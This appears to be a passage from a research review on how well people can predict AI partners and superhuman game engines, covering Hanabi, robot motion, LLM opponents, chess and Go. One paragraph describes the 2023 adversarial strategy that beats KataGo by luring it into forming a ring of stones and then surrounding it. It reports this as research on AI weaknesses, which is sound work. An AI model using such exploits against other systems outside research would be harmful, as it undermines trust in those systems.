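Because hints contain so little information, players infer more from them than their literal content. Among people, a hint about a newly drawn card can mean "play this now". Agents that practice with copies of themselves can settle on conventions that nobody else would guess. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to signal that the partner's newest card was playable.

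*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) collected the published scores of many agents in two-player games. The table gives four of them. The test conditions differed, so small differences in score mean little.

| Agent | With a copy of itself | With unfamiliar AI partners | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD (learned) | 24.0 | 3.0 | not tested |
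| SAD+AUX (learned) | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play (learned) | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
| Intentional AI (rule-based) | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |

In Hanabi, SAD played almost perfectly with a copy of itself but failed with other partners. SAD+AUX played adequately with unfamiliar AI partners but not with people. The Intentional AI, whose rules draw on how people communicate, did better with people than with a copy of itself. For comparison, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports an average score of 17 for pairs of people on one Hanabi website.

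*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) introduced Other-Play, whose training discourages conventions that depend on an arbitrary choice, such as giving red a meaning that yellow could equally have had. Siu and colleagues expected people to play better with it, and to prefer it, because its designers had optimized it for unfamiliar partners. They compared it with SmartBot, the rule-based agent that scored highest when paired with a copy of itself.

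Each of 29 participants played three games with each agent without knowing which was which. The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but when participants compared the agents afterwards, they favored SmartBot on every question except mental workload, where opinion was split. They said they preferred playing with it, trusted it more, understood it better and felt better understood by it.

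Even some of the people who did best with Other-Play disliked it. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with it. They scored a total of 57, 68 and 70 over three games with Other-Play and only 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot, yet all three gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. Comments suggest that people sometimes found working with Other-Play undemanding only because they had given up. One participant complained that the agent discarded cards after receiving information about them.

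The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced rated Other-Play lower than the ten novices did on teamwork, comfort and how well they understood its intentions. The two groups gave SmartBot similar ratings. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognizing familiar situations, which is difficult when a partner doesn't follow the conventions they know.

These ratings don't show how well anyone could predict either agent, because participants never had to say which card an agent would play next. The researchers measured predictability by asking "Which agent was more reliable?", but a partner can consistently play badly. In a direct test, they would stop the game before the agent's turn and have participants predict its move, as in a forward simulation test.

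### Later studies of partners

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, had partly different results. In it, 241 people played four games with each of two agents drawn from a set of eight. They rated each agent on six statements, including "I understand the bot's intentions" and "The bot is predictable", and the researchers added up the ratings.

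Other-Play and SmartBot now received similar ratings, unlike in the 2021 study. One reason for the difference may be that most participants in 2021 were experienced players. The novices in that study also rated the two about equally.

Some of the highest ratings went to agents trained by a method called off-belief learning, so people can like learned partners as well as rule-based ones. The simplest of these agents plays only on the facts of the game. It infers nothing from its partner's behavior and therefore takes hints literally. Each more advanced version assumes that its partner plays like the version before it. The strongest averaged 24.2 when paired with a copy of itself.

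The team's score correlated only weakly with the ratings, at 0.20, once the researchers left out an agent that played at random. The variety of an agent's actions had a slightly stronger correlation, at 0.30. An agent can vary its actions from one situation to the next and still be predictable in each, so this correlation doesn't show that people prefer unpredictable partners. It is also based on only seven agents. Three of them were the popular off-belief agents, which had the most varied actions, so anything else that made them popular would produce the same result.

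Participants could also press a button whenever a partner's move seemed questionable. Of the clicks made after the agent played a card, 43% concerned a card already known to be unplayable. The 2025 study suggests training agents to avoid moves that look irrational in the short term, even if they would help later, or telling people about such moves beforehand.

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) again relies on ratings. The study developed questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems, partly by having 94 people play Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent.

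### Predictable and legible motion

People who work beside a robot may not know where it is going while it moves. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion, which matches what an observer who knows the goal expects, from legible motion, which lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it early.

The two inferences run in opposite directions, from the goal to the motion and from the motion to the goal. Dragan and colleagues model both by assuming that observers expect the robot to move efficiently. If C is the cost of a path, such as its length, a simple model of the first inference is

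P(path | goal) ∝ exp(−C(path))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the cheapest path to the goal is the most predictable. Bayes' rule then gives the second inference:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−detour)

detour = C(path so far) + C(cheapest way to finish) − C(cheapest whole path)

The detour is how wasteful the robot's movement would be if it were heading for a given goal. A larger detour makes that goal less likely.

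Suppose two cups stand 20 cm apart on a table, and a robot's hand starts 40 cm back from the midpoint between them. The hand is going to the cup on the right, but an observer initially thinks it is equally likely to go to either. Cost is the length of the path in centimeters. The table compares a straight path with two that swing out to the right over the first 10 cm and then head straight for the cup.

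| Position after moving 10 cm forward | Extra length of the whole path | Likelihood compared with the straight path, if the goal is known | Chance the observer gives the right-hand cup at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 cm to the right (straight path) | 0 cm | 1 | 83% |
| 6 cm to the right | 0.7 cm | 0.50 | 98% |
| 10 cm to the right | 2.9 cm | 0.05 | 99.8% |

The straight path is the most predictable of the three and the least legible. Someone who knows the goal would consider the slight swing only half as likely as the straight path, but the swing makes the goal much clearer to someone who doesn't know it. If there were only one cup, the swing would have no purpose, and a person working beside the robot might wonder what it was doing.

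The experiments by Dragan and colleagues confirmed that predictability and legibility can conflict in this way. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) then used a program to search for more legible paths, limiting how far the paths could depart from what an observer would expect. People new to robots found the robot's goal significantly easier to infer when its motion stayed within the limit. Motion beyond the limit confused them and made them significantly less confident that they knew what the robot intended.

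The formula would not predict this loss of confidence in the cup example, where the widest swing gives the highest probability. The formula includes only two goals, but a real observer who sees a very strange movement can also suspect that the robot is going somewhere else or has malfunctioned.

Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, tested predictable and legible motion in a physical task that people and a robot did together. The results suggest that both kinds of motion improve performance, make the collaboration more fluent, and increase trust and comfort.

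Software can also display a partner's intentions directly. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) adds arrows to Overcooked that show the AI cook's likely next steps. For example, two arrows to the right and one up may mean the cook is about to put an onion in the top-left pot.

### What people expect of language-model opponents

Players also need to predict an opponent whose choice affects their own result. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, studied this with a number-guessing game. Three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3. Tied players split the prize.

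The target can't be higher than 67, so it makes no sense to choose a higher number. If nobody does, the target can't be higher than 44, and so on. After 11 steps, only zero is left. Zero is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning that if everybody chooses it, nobody can gain by choosing another number. But most people stop after a few steps, so a player's best choice depends on how many steps they expect the others to take.

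In April 2024, 72 students played against two other participants and later against ChatGPT and Claude. The numbers they chose averaged 23 against the language models and 29 against people (p = 0.004). The share who chose zero rose from 4.2% against people to 15.3% against the models.

Of the 11 students who chose zero against the models, six explained that the models would be able to reason their way to zero. Another four expected the models to cooperate by choosing zero so that everyone shared the prize, although all three players could have shared it by choosing any other number in common.

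Both expectations were wrong, because ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 had each chosen 50 when the researchers gave them the game. Claude deduced that the target could not exceed about 67 but went no further. ChatGPT confused the game with the centipede game.

The mistake did not hurt the students' results. If x is a student's number and both models choose 50, the target is 2(x + 100)/9, and any x from 0 to 49 wins. For a student who chose 0, the target was 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. Against eight such opponents instead of two, the target would have been 29.6, and the same student would have lost.

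The evidence that people treat language models differently is also weaker than it looks from the averages. Everyone played against people first, so some may have chosen lower numbers against the models because they had thought about the game for longer. To check this, Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the session in which students played the three-player game first, before practicing on other versions. The difference between the averages fell from 6 to 4.1 points and was no longer significant (p = 0.153). Choosing zero remained more common against the models (16.7% compared with 5.6%), but that difference was not quite significant either (p = 0.066).

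The students' expectations also differ from those in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, where people predicted that GPT-4o would choose much as people do. But most students did not choose zero against the models. The researchers also inferred the students' expectations from the numbers they chose and the explanations they gave, without asking them to predict the models' choices.

The students' expectations have some support as a view of language models in general. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews 15 studies that compare language models with people in strategic games, and concludes that the models are usually fairer, more cooperative or closer to the Nash equilibrium than people are. But one of the studies found that models did poorly in games that require coordination, such as one in which two players want to meet but prefer different places. Another found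 that GPT-3.5 played much like people while GPT-4 was "hyper-rational", so an expectation that is right for one model may be wrong for another.

The review also cites a study of a simulated market in which language models' behavior varied less than people's. Opponents that behave alike should be easier to predict once a player has seen a few of them. But the students learned the models' numbers only at the end of the experiment, so they could not use them to make predictions.

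## How far chess and Go players can anticipate superhuman moves

The students in the number-guessing game overestimated how well language models would reason. The best chess and Go programs, by contrast, play much better than any person. According to a well-known argument, people therefore cannot predict all of these programs' moves.

### The argument from Deep Blue

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, a page on a website about the theory of advanced AI, explains the argument with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves, so someone who plays worse than Deep Blue can't predict them all. Its programmers gave up the ability to foresee its exact moves when they built a program that played better than they did. The name refers to the science fiction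 writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write a story about a character far more intelligent than he was.

People can still be confident about who will win when they can't predict the moves. In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compares this to a friend driving you to the airport in a strange city. You don't know whether your friend will turn left or right at the next intersection, but you know that you will reach the airport. Yudkowsky also imagines a game between Kasparov and a weaker grandmaster. To predict either player's move, he could only look for the best move he could find himself, so he would make the same prediction for both. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only his prediction of the result.

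A thought experiment on the Arbital page shows why move predictions don't capture everything a person knows about a strong player. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and its human opponent gives each a 5% chance. Her forecast is perfectly calibrated, although it doesn't discriminate between moves. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using her probabilities. She makes the same forecast for both programs' next moves but expects RandomBlue to play much worse. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, it has probably found something she overlooked and her chances of winning look worse, whereas the same move by RandomBlue gives her reason to think her chances have improved.

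In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) turns the argument into a proof by contradiction that applies to any system smarter than people, but he accepts that people may still predict such a system better than chance.

The proof rules out predicting every move a stronger player makes, but a person could foresee nine moves out of ten and lose because of the tenth. The proof is therefore consistent with people foreseeing 5% of the moves or 95%.

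The argument also assumes that people have no help. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* says that programmers of a superhuman chess program lose the ability to predict its exact moves "without machine aid". A beginner who runs a copy of a program that always plays the same way can predict every move. She could also use the copy to play as well as the program, so this doesn't contradict the argument. Another exception is a game so simple that people already know the best strategy. Nobody can play tic-tac-toe at a superhuman level, so a perfect tic-tac-toe program need not surprise anyone.

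### How often people and chess engines choose the same move

A forward simulation test would directly measure how many of an engine's moves people can foresee. Records of ordinary games give an indirect estimate. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) measured how often chess engines chose the move a person had played in the same position.

The positions came from games on Lichess, a chess website where the average rating was 1525. The researchers sorted the games into nine groups by the players' ratings, from 1100 to 1900, with about 500,000 positions per group. They left out the first five moves by each side, which players often know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left on the clock.

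The researchers tested two kinds of engine. Stockfish searches through possible continuations and scores the resulting positions. At the time, it scored them using rules written by experts. Leela is an open-source version of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers compared versions of Stockfish that searched to different depths and versions of Leela from different stages of its training. They also built a program, Maia, to imitate people.

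The table shows each program's highest move-matching rate and the group of players whose moves it matched at that rate. The numbers after "Leela" are internal ratings and cannot be compared with the players' ratings.

| Program | Highest move-matching rate | Players' rating group |
|---|---|---|
| Leela 1000 | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela 2200 | 37.1% | 1100 |
| Leela 3200 | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
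| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Maia 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |

A move-matching rate measures prediction in both directions. If Leela and a player choose the same move in 46 of 100 positions, Leela's choice correctly predicts the player's move 46 times. A player who guesses that Leela will play the move she would play herself is also right 46 times. This is essentially how Yudkowsky said he would predict Kasparov.

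An accuracy of 46% is far better than the 5% expected from guessing at random among 20 legal moves. But someone with that accuracy has only about a 1 in 2,400 chance of predicting ten moves in a row, assuming that success on one move doesn't affect the next. They can therefore predict many of a strong engine's moves but have almost no chance of predicting a whole game this way.

Better players would have only a small advantage in predicting an engine's moves. Stockfish at depth 15 matched the moves of players rated 1900 only about 5 percentage points more often than those of players rated 1100, even though a player rated 800 points above her opponent should score about 99% under the standard Elo formula. Most versions of Leela matched weak and strong players about equally often.

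The chess results don't fit Yampolskiy's suggested rule of thumb that a system will surprise people in proportion to how much more intelligent it is than they are. Leela matched people's moves more often as it became stronger, and the strongest versions of Stockfish all matched them at almost the same rate, despite considerable differences in strength. Early versions of Leela were hard to predict because their play was still close to random. Strong engines usually make good moves, and people can find many of them too.

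### What Maia adds

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a separate version of Maia for each of the nine rating groups, using 12 million games per group. Maia predicts which move a person will make instead of looking for the best move. It uses the current position and the last six moves by each player, but doesn't search ahead, because searching made its predictions worse.

Each version of Maia predicted the moves of players near the level it was trained on most accurately. Weakened versions of Stockfish and Leela didn't show this pattern. A Stockfish engine with a shallow search may lose as often as a weak player does, but it doesn't make the same moves.

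If a player rated 1900 predicted that a program would make the same move she would, she would be right 53% of the time about Maia, which was trained to imitate players like her, and 46% of the time about the strongest Leela. So a large share of her errors about Leela may have nothing to do with its superior play. Players at the same level often choose different moves, which makes one player's choice an unreliable guide to another's. Maia is also an imperfect imitation, and a larger version was slightly more accurate.

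Maia 1900 chose the same move as Leela 3200 in 63% of positions and Maia 1100 did so in 57%, compared with 46% for individual players. One reason is that Maia picks the move it predicts is most likely for players at a given level, which removes many individual quirks and mistakes. If 60% of players would make Leela's move in some position and the rest would split among other moves, predicting the most popular move would be correct, but only 60% of players would be correct if they guessed their own move.

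People might therefore predict Leela's moves better by considering what most players would do than what they would do themselves, if they can judge other players' choices accurately. Maia needed millions of games to learn to predict what players would do. Still, a model of players well below the website's average could predict more than half of a very strong engine's moves without searching ahead.

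Playing as well as an engine doesn't necessarily make someone able to predict its moves, because strong players may choose different moves in the same position. Leela 3200 and Stockfish at depth 15 chose the same move in only 47% of positions. The argument from Deep Blue shows only that someone who could predict an engine's every move could play as well as it does.

### What the move-matching rate misses

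People who try to predict an engine don't have to guess the move they would play themselves. A player who knows that an engine often gives up pawns for an attack may do better than 46%. She could also do worse, just as the workers who predicted Vicki's exact answers without feedback did worse than a simple strategy. The matching rate therefore estimates how well people would do if they guessed their own move, and is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how well they can predict.

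The players were also trying to win, usually in games with 3 to 15 minutes per side. With more time per position, they might have found the engine's move more often.

A match on an easy move counts as much as a match on a difficult one. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that Leela and Maia both matched people more often when one move was much better than all the others. Such a move is often obvious, like recapturing a piece. A player who foresees 18 of Leela's 40 moves in a game may have foreseen mostly obvious moves and missed the one that decides the game.

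When a player can guess only one move, a near miss counts as a complete failure. If two moves are almost equally good and she thinks Leela is equally likely to make either, she understands the position well, but her guess will be wrong half the time. A test that asked for probabilities could give her credit for this and show whether she knows which positions are likely to surprise her.

The positions came from games between people. A strong engine's moves may lead to positions that people rarely see, where their guesses could be worse. The engines are from 2020 or earlier, and the researchers limited Stockfish's search, so the figures may not apply to today's strongest engines.

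### Move 37

The best-known surprising move by a machine comes from Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players usually make this move, called a shoulder hit, closer to the edge, because on the fifth line it lets the opponent take a lot of territory along the side.

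AlphaGo's developers had first trained it to predict human moves, so it could estimate how likely a person was to play this move. In its account of the match, Google put the chance at 1 in 10,000. By the symmetry described earlier, a player who tried to predict AlphaGo by guessing the move she would play herself would have had almost no chance of being right.

Hassabis (2016) reported in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* that AlphaGo's creative moves in this game surprised the expert commentators. One of them, the American professional Michael Redmond, called it "a beautiful, innovative game". Fan Hui, a professional who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous October, says on Google Arts & Culture that no experienced human player would ever have made the move. Lee said he had considered AlphaGo merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but the move changed his view, and DeepMind quotes him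 as saying, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

A low probability doesn't show that a move is beyond human ability. According to Google, AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game against Lee Sedol had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, and so did Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, three days later. AlphaGo replied to move 78 with a mistake and lost the game, its only defeat of the match.

Such moves are also more common as a group than the 1 in 10,000 figure suggests. A Go board has 361 points, so a player often has more than 200 legal moves. If 200 of them each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, a person will play one of them about once every 50 turns. Most of these moves would probably be bad. Moves 37 and 78 were unusual because they were good as well as improbable.

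It is harder to say how often AlphaGo made such moves, because commentators pick out the moves that surprise them and have little reason to count the ones that don't. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don’t Care*, mentions two earlier moves in the same game that broke with professional habits. At move 13, AlphaGo played elsewhere when professionals would first have extended their position at the bottom of the board. Move 15 was a kind of threat that players usually save for much later, and move 37 helped to make it work. Fan, in *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, a commentary on games the program played against itself, tells readers that a startling 20th move is not a misprint.

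Other comments suggest that much of AlphaGo's play looked familiar. After the first game, the Korean commentator Kim Sung-ryong said it had played like a human professional without the emotions, according to Scientific American's *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion*. A year later, the world's top player, Ke Jie, lost to a newer version. He said AlphaGo's play had been "pretty close to human beings" in 2016 but was now like that of a "God of Go" (Fortune, 2017).

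Players might have predicted even AlphaGo's move 37 with a machine's help. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) analyzed the game with KataGo, a later Go program, which would have played one other exchange of moves first and then the same move.

### When people are wrong about who will win

The argument from Deep Blue holds only if people already know which player is stronger. Many did not know this before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in Seoul. Two experts on computer games, Schaeffer and Fotland, expected Lee Sedol to win, according to Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*. Hajin Lee, a professional player and the secretary-general of the International Go Federation, gave the two players equal chances, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. Google admits that AlphaGo's 4–1 victory surprised its developers too.

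Experts also had trouble judging the games as they watched. In the second game, AlphaGo's estimates favored it from about the midway point, while professional commentators couldn't tell who was ahead, according to the American Go E-Journal. Hassabis wrote that an early move by AlphaGo in the fifth game looked like a mistake but might have been creative and effective. If professionals can't tell a program's mistakes from its best ideas, they will find it hard to learn when it errs.

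A program that has beaten the best players can still have serious weaknesses, though people may assume it has none. In 2023, Wang and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, and it found an unusual strategy that wins even when KataGo plays at a superhuman level. Amateurs can learn the strategy and use it without a computer's help.

The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones around a group of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't respond to the threat until it is too late to save the ring. A good human player would normally notice the threat, so someone who assumes that any player strong enough to beat world champions can protect a large group of stones will confidently predict the wrong result.

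KataGo's victories over ordinary opponents are still as predictable as before, since those opponents are unlikely to discover the attack by chance. People who know about the attack can foresee this failure better than they can foresee most of KataGo's good moves, because it can be described briefly, like Marvin's errors on small circles. Developers have since trained Go programs to resist the attack, which made the original strategy less effective, but by 2024 researchers had found new variants that still beat the improved programs.

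## Whether players learn to anticipate stronger engines

Serious Go players now routinely study with superhuman programs, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025). If this teaches them how the programs choose moves, they should get better at predicting those moves, even in positions they have never seen. But players can also improve by memorizing what a program does in common positions, which won't help them predict its moves in other positions.

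### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. It covers only the first 60 moves of each game, because people seem to learn from AI mainly in the early stages.

The researchers used KataGo to judge each move. It estimated the player's chance of winning after the move she made and after the move KataGo would have made instead. With both win rates in percent, the decision quality index (DQI) is

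DQI = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the player's move gives 49%, the DQI is 97. The average DQI changed little from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and superhuman programs became available.

To measure novelty, the researchers found the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in their records. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game whose first new sequence came at move 10 scored 50. After superhuman programs appeared, players began to produce new sequences earlier.

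These new moves also improved. Before the programs, the move that broke with known sequences was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards it was 0.09 points worse, because new moves had improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60.

A natural experiment suggests that Go players improved around 2016 because of the programs rather than some other change. The review *Computers and chess masters* describes a study in which Go players in the Korean Army, who had no access to the programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The review also reports that Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found that the gain leveled off at about two percentage points in less than two years.

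Professionals remain far weaker than the programs. No human Go player has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, reached 5,185. Under the standard formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it. By the argument from Deep Blue, then, these players still cannot foresee all of AlphaGo Zero's moves.

### Copying a program or understanding it

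Players can make better moves without being able to anticipate a program, so how often their moves match the program's is more direct evidence. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes research that replayed 300 years of human games with a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. The program's moves matched the human players' increasingly often over that period, with a steep rise since 2017. A professional who predicts that such a program will play the move she would choose is therefore right more often than before.

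One possible reason is that players copy the programs' moves. A player who has memorized a program's reply can predict it in that position, but she may have no idea what it will do after an unfamiliar move.

Shin and colleagues tested whether memorization could explain the improvement. When they left out the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves had still improved. The quality of play also rose for moves 21 to 50. Players could hardly have memorized KataGo's reply to the whole position at that stage, because 99% of games had reached a sequence that was new to the records by move 21.

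The researchers then examined moves made just after an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorized sequence would no longer apply. These replies had also improved. Finally, they added 600,000 moves from games between AI programs to the records, as if those games predated 2016. Players still seemed to leave known sequences earlier than before, so they were not just repeating novelties from those games.

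These tests make it unlikely that players only memorized moves. But a Go position that is new overall often contains familiar corner patterns, where a player can use a memorized sequence. The 600,000 added moves are also only a sample of what professionals may have seen while studying.

The tests also don't show that players can predict the programs in new positions. The first test leaves out every move on which the player and KataGo agreed, so it shows that people chose better moves of their own. Their choices can still differ from KataGo's, just as Leela's often differ from Stockfish's. Researchers could test prediction more directly by measuring how often players match KataGo after move 20, or by stopping games there and asking players to predict its move.

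### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested whether four top chess grandmasters could learn to find AlphaZero's moves in positions they had not seen before. The researchers wanted to teach them ideas that AlphaZero uses but people don't, so they first had to find such ideas inside the program.

AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before it moves. Each position along the way produces a list of activations, z, in its neural network. The researchers compared a continuation that AlphaZero favored with a worse one from the same starting position. They then looked for a list of weights, v, that gave the positions in the better continuation a higher score:

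v · z (better continuation) > v · z (worse continuation)

Among the lists that did this, they preferred ones with few large weights. They call the result a concept, and it resembles the direction for empathy in the study of chatbot traits. The researchers in that study chose the trait in advance, but here nobody knew beforehand what a concept would mean.

Many concepts found this way are not useful for teaching. To filter these out, the researchers trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions where a concept was prominent. They kept the concept only if the training helped the weaker version choose the same moves as the full version in other such positions. This teachability test removed 97.6% of the concepts.

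The researchers then removed concepts that were not new to people. They kept only those that could be reconstructed more accurately from activations in AlphaZero's games than from activations in human games, which eliminated 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first test. About 17 of every 1,000 concepts would pass both tests.

The grandmasters first chose moves in a set of puzzle positions. They then studied positions with the same concepts, along with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally chose moves in new positions. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The table shows the published percentages and the corresponding numbers of puzzles.

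| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's continuations | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 46%. This test is closer to forward simulation than the Go records are, because the players had to find AlphaZero's move in unfamiliar positions. However, they were looking for the best move and might have answered differently if asked to predict AlphaZero's.

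The total improvement was 11 more correct answers out of 52. Five came from the first grandmaster, whose initial score of zero could not have gone down. The other three together went from 33% to 48%, a gain of six answers that could be due to chance.

The study also had no control group, such as grandmasters who spent the middle phase on AlphaZero positions unrelated to the concepts. It is therefore hard to tell whether the four players learned the concepts or only learned that the answers tended to be unusual moves. The last set of puzzles may also have been easier than the first.

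In the version published in 2025, Schut and colleagues conclude that a machine can teach new knowledge "at the highest human level". The results are encouraging but don't show how much of what they learned the players could use in a game. The puzzles came from positions where a concept was prominent, but in a game players have to notice for themselves that it applies.

### Explaining why one move is better than another

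The grandmasters had to work out AlphaZero's concepts from examples because the concepts had no names. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, tried to put an engine's preferences into words. Their explanations are contrastive, meaning they describe what becomes true after one move but not after another. For example, the better move might put the opponent's king under pressure.

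The researchers write each such idea, or motif, as a short computer program that returns "true" or "false" for any position. They can then test whether an explanation also holds for continuations that the language model had not seen when it proposed the explanation.

They took 100 positions from games between masters. For each one, the chess engine Stockfish 18 generated continuations after its best move and after a weaker alternative. A language model saw four positions of each kind and suggested motifs that separated them. The researchers then tested the motifs on 24 new positions:

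- eight that followed the best move, where the motif should be true
- eight that followed the weaker move, where it should be false
- eight where the player made the best move but lost the advantage through a later mistake, where it should also be false

A motif's score is the lowest of its three success rates. The last group catches explanations that depend on irrelevant details. In one example, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the first two groups, but the pawn was also on d6 after the later mistake, so it couldn't have been the reason for the advantage.

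When the researchers asked language models for motifs directly, the models often gave details like this. The eight models' average scores ranged from 3% to 17%. Press and Golubev's method, BinProp, has the model build a collection of general motifs first. The model proposes motifs one at a time, and software checks each one on 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. Being ahead in material, for instance, is true of 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, a difference of 56 percentage points. BinProp keeps a motif if the difference exceeds one percentage point and the motif doesn't largely duplicate a better one.

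BinProp explains a move by picking the motifs that best separate the example positions, giving more weight to those with a larger general difference. This raised every model's average score, to between 17% and 30%, and improved all eight models' scores in Go.

These scores are still low. Tossing a coin for each position would average about 35%, because the score is the lowest of three rates that would each be around half, and the lowest is usually somewhat below that. Real motifs can score lower because positions from the same game resemble each other, and a motif that is true of all 24 positions scores zero. BinProp produces better explanations than direct questions do, but many of them don't carry over to new continuations.

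Higher scores seem to reflect useful chess knowledge. The researchers used sets of ten motifs to judge which of two continuations was better, and the sets with higher scores agreed with Stockfish more often (a correlation of 0.66).

Press and Golubev also tested people, asking fifteen titled chess players to choose which of two explanations better explained why a position favored one side. The study did not test whether the players could predict the engine. They preferred BinProp's explanation in 60% of 232 choices (95% confidence interval 49% to 71%), so the preference could be due to chance. When two players judged the same pair, they agreed only 63% of the time.

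Even a clear preference for an explanation would be weak evidence that it helps people predict an engine's moves. Hase and Bansal found that explanations people rated highly did not reliably help them predict a classifier's outputs. A chess player would also have to calculate the continuations herself to tell which move leads to the advantage described, whereas the language models received theirs from Stockfish.

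### Engines that a weaker partner can follow

Developers can also adapt the engine to the player. Players who take an engine's advice often can't follow it up, because the move depends on later moves that they fail to see. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) built strong engines that leave a weaker partner in positions it can handle.

They tested these engines in two kinds of team chess. Each team pairs a strong member with a weak one, Maia 1100, the program trained to imitate players rated 1100. In the tag-team format, a coin toss before every move decides which member makes it, and they can't consult each other. In "hand and brain", a popular variant, the strong member (the "brain") names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak one (the "hand") chooses a move with it. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that as the "brain" he often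 picks a slightly worse option because it suits his partner better.

The researchers developed three kinds of engine:

- The tree engine searches ahead using only Maia's judgments about which moves are likely and how good the positions are.
- The expector simulates what its partner and opponents are likely to do and chooses the option with the best average result. In the tag-team format, it looks two moves ahead and considers every combination of coin tosses.
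- The attuned engine is a version of Leela with extra training on 10,000 games between teams of Leela and Maia.

Each engine and its Maia partner played against a team of Leela and Maia. The table gives the share of points each engine's team won, with a draw counting as half a win. The last column shows how the engines did against Leela in ordinary chess, without partners. The attuned engine has two figures there because the researchers trained a separate version for each format.

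| Strong member | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% (tag-team version) |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% and 4.5% |
| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three engines beat Leela in teams, although they were much weaker than Leela on their own. Being weaker was not in itself an advantage, since a team with Maia in both roles lost heavily.

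The expector won in the tag-team format because its Maia partner played better than Leela's partner. The expector itself gave up an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning probability per move, slightly more than Leela's 1.16, but its partner gave up only 3.37, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner.

Part of this difference came from setting traps for the other team's Maia. Hamade and colleagues made one version of the expector that only tried to induce mistakes by the opposing Maia, which scored 62.5%, and another that only tried to help its own partner, which scored 57.0%. The expector's 66.5% therefore overstates how much easier it made the game for its partner.

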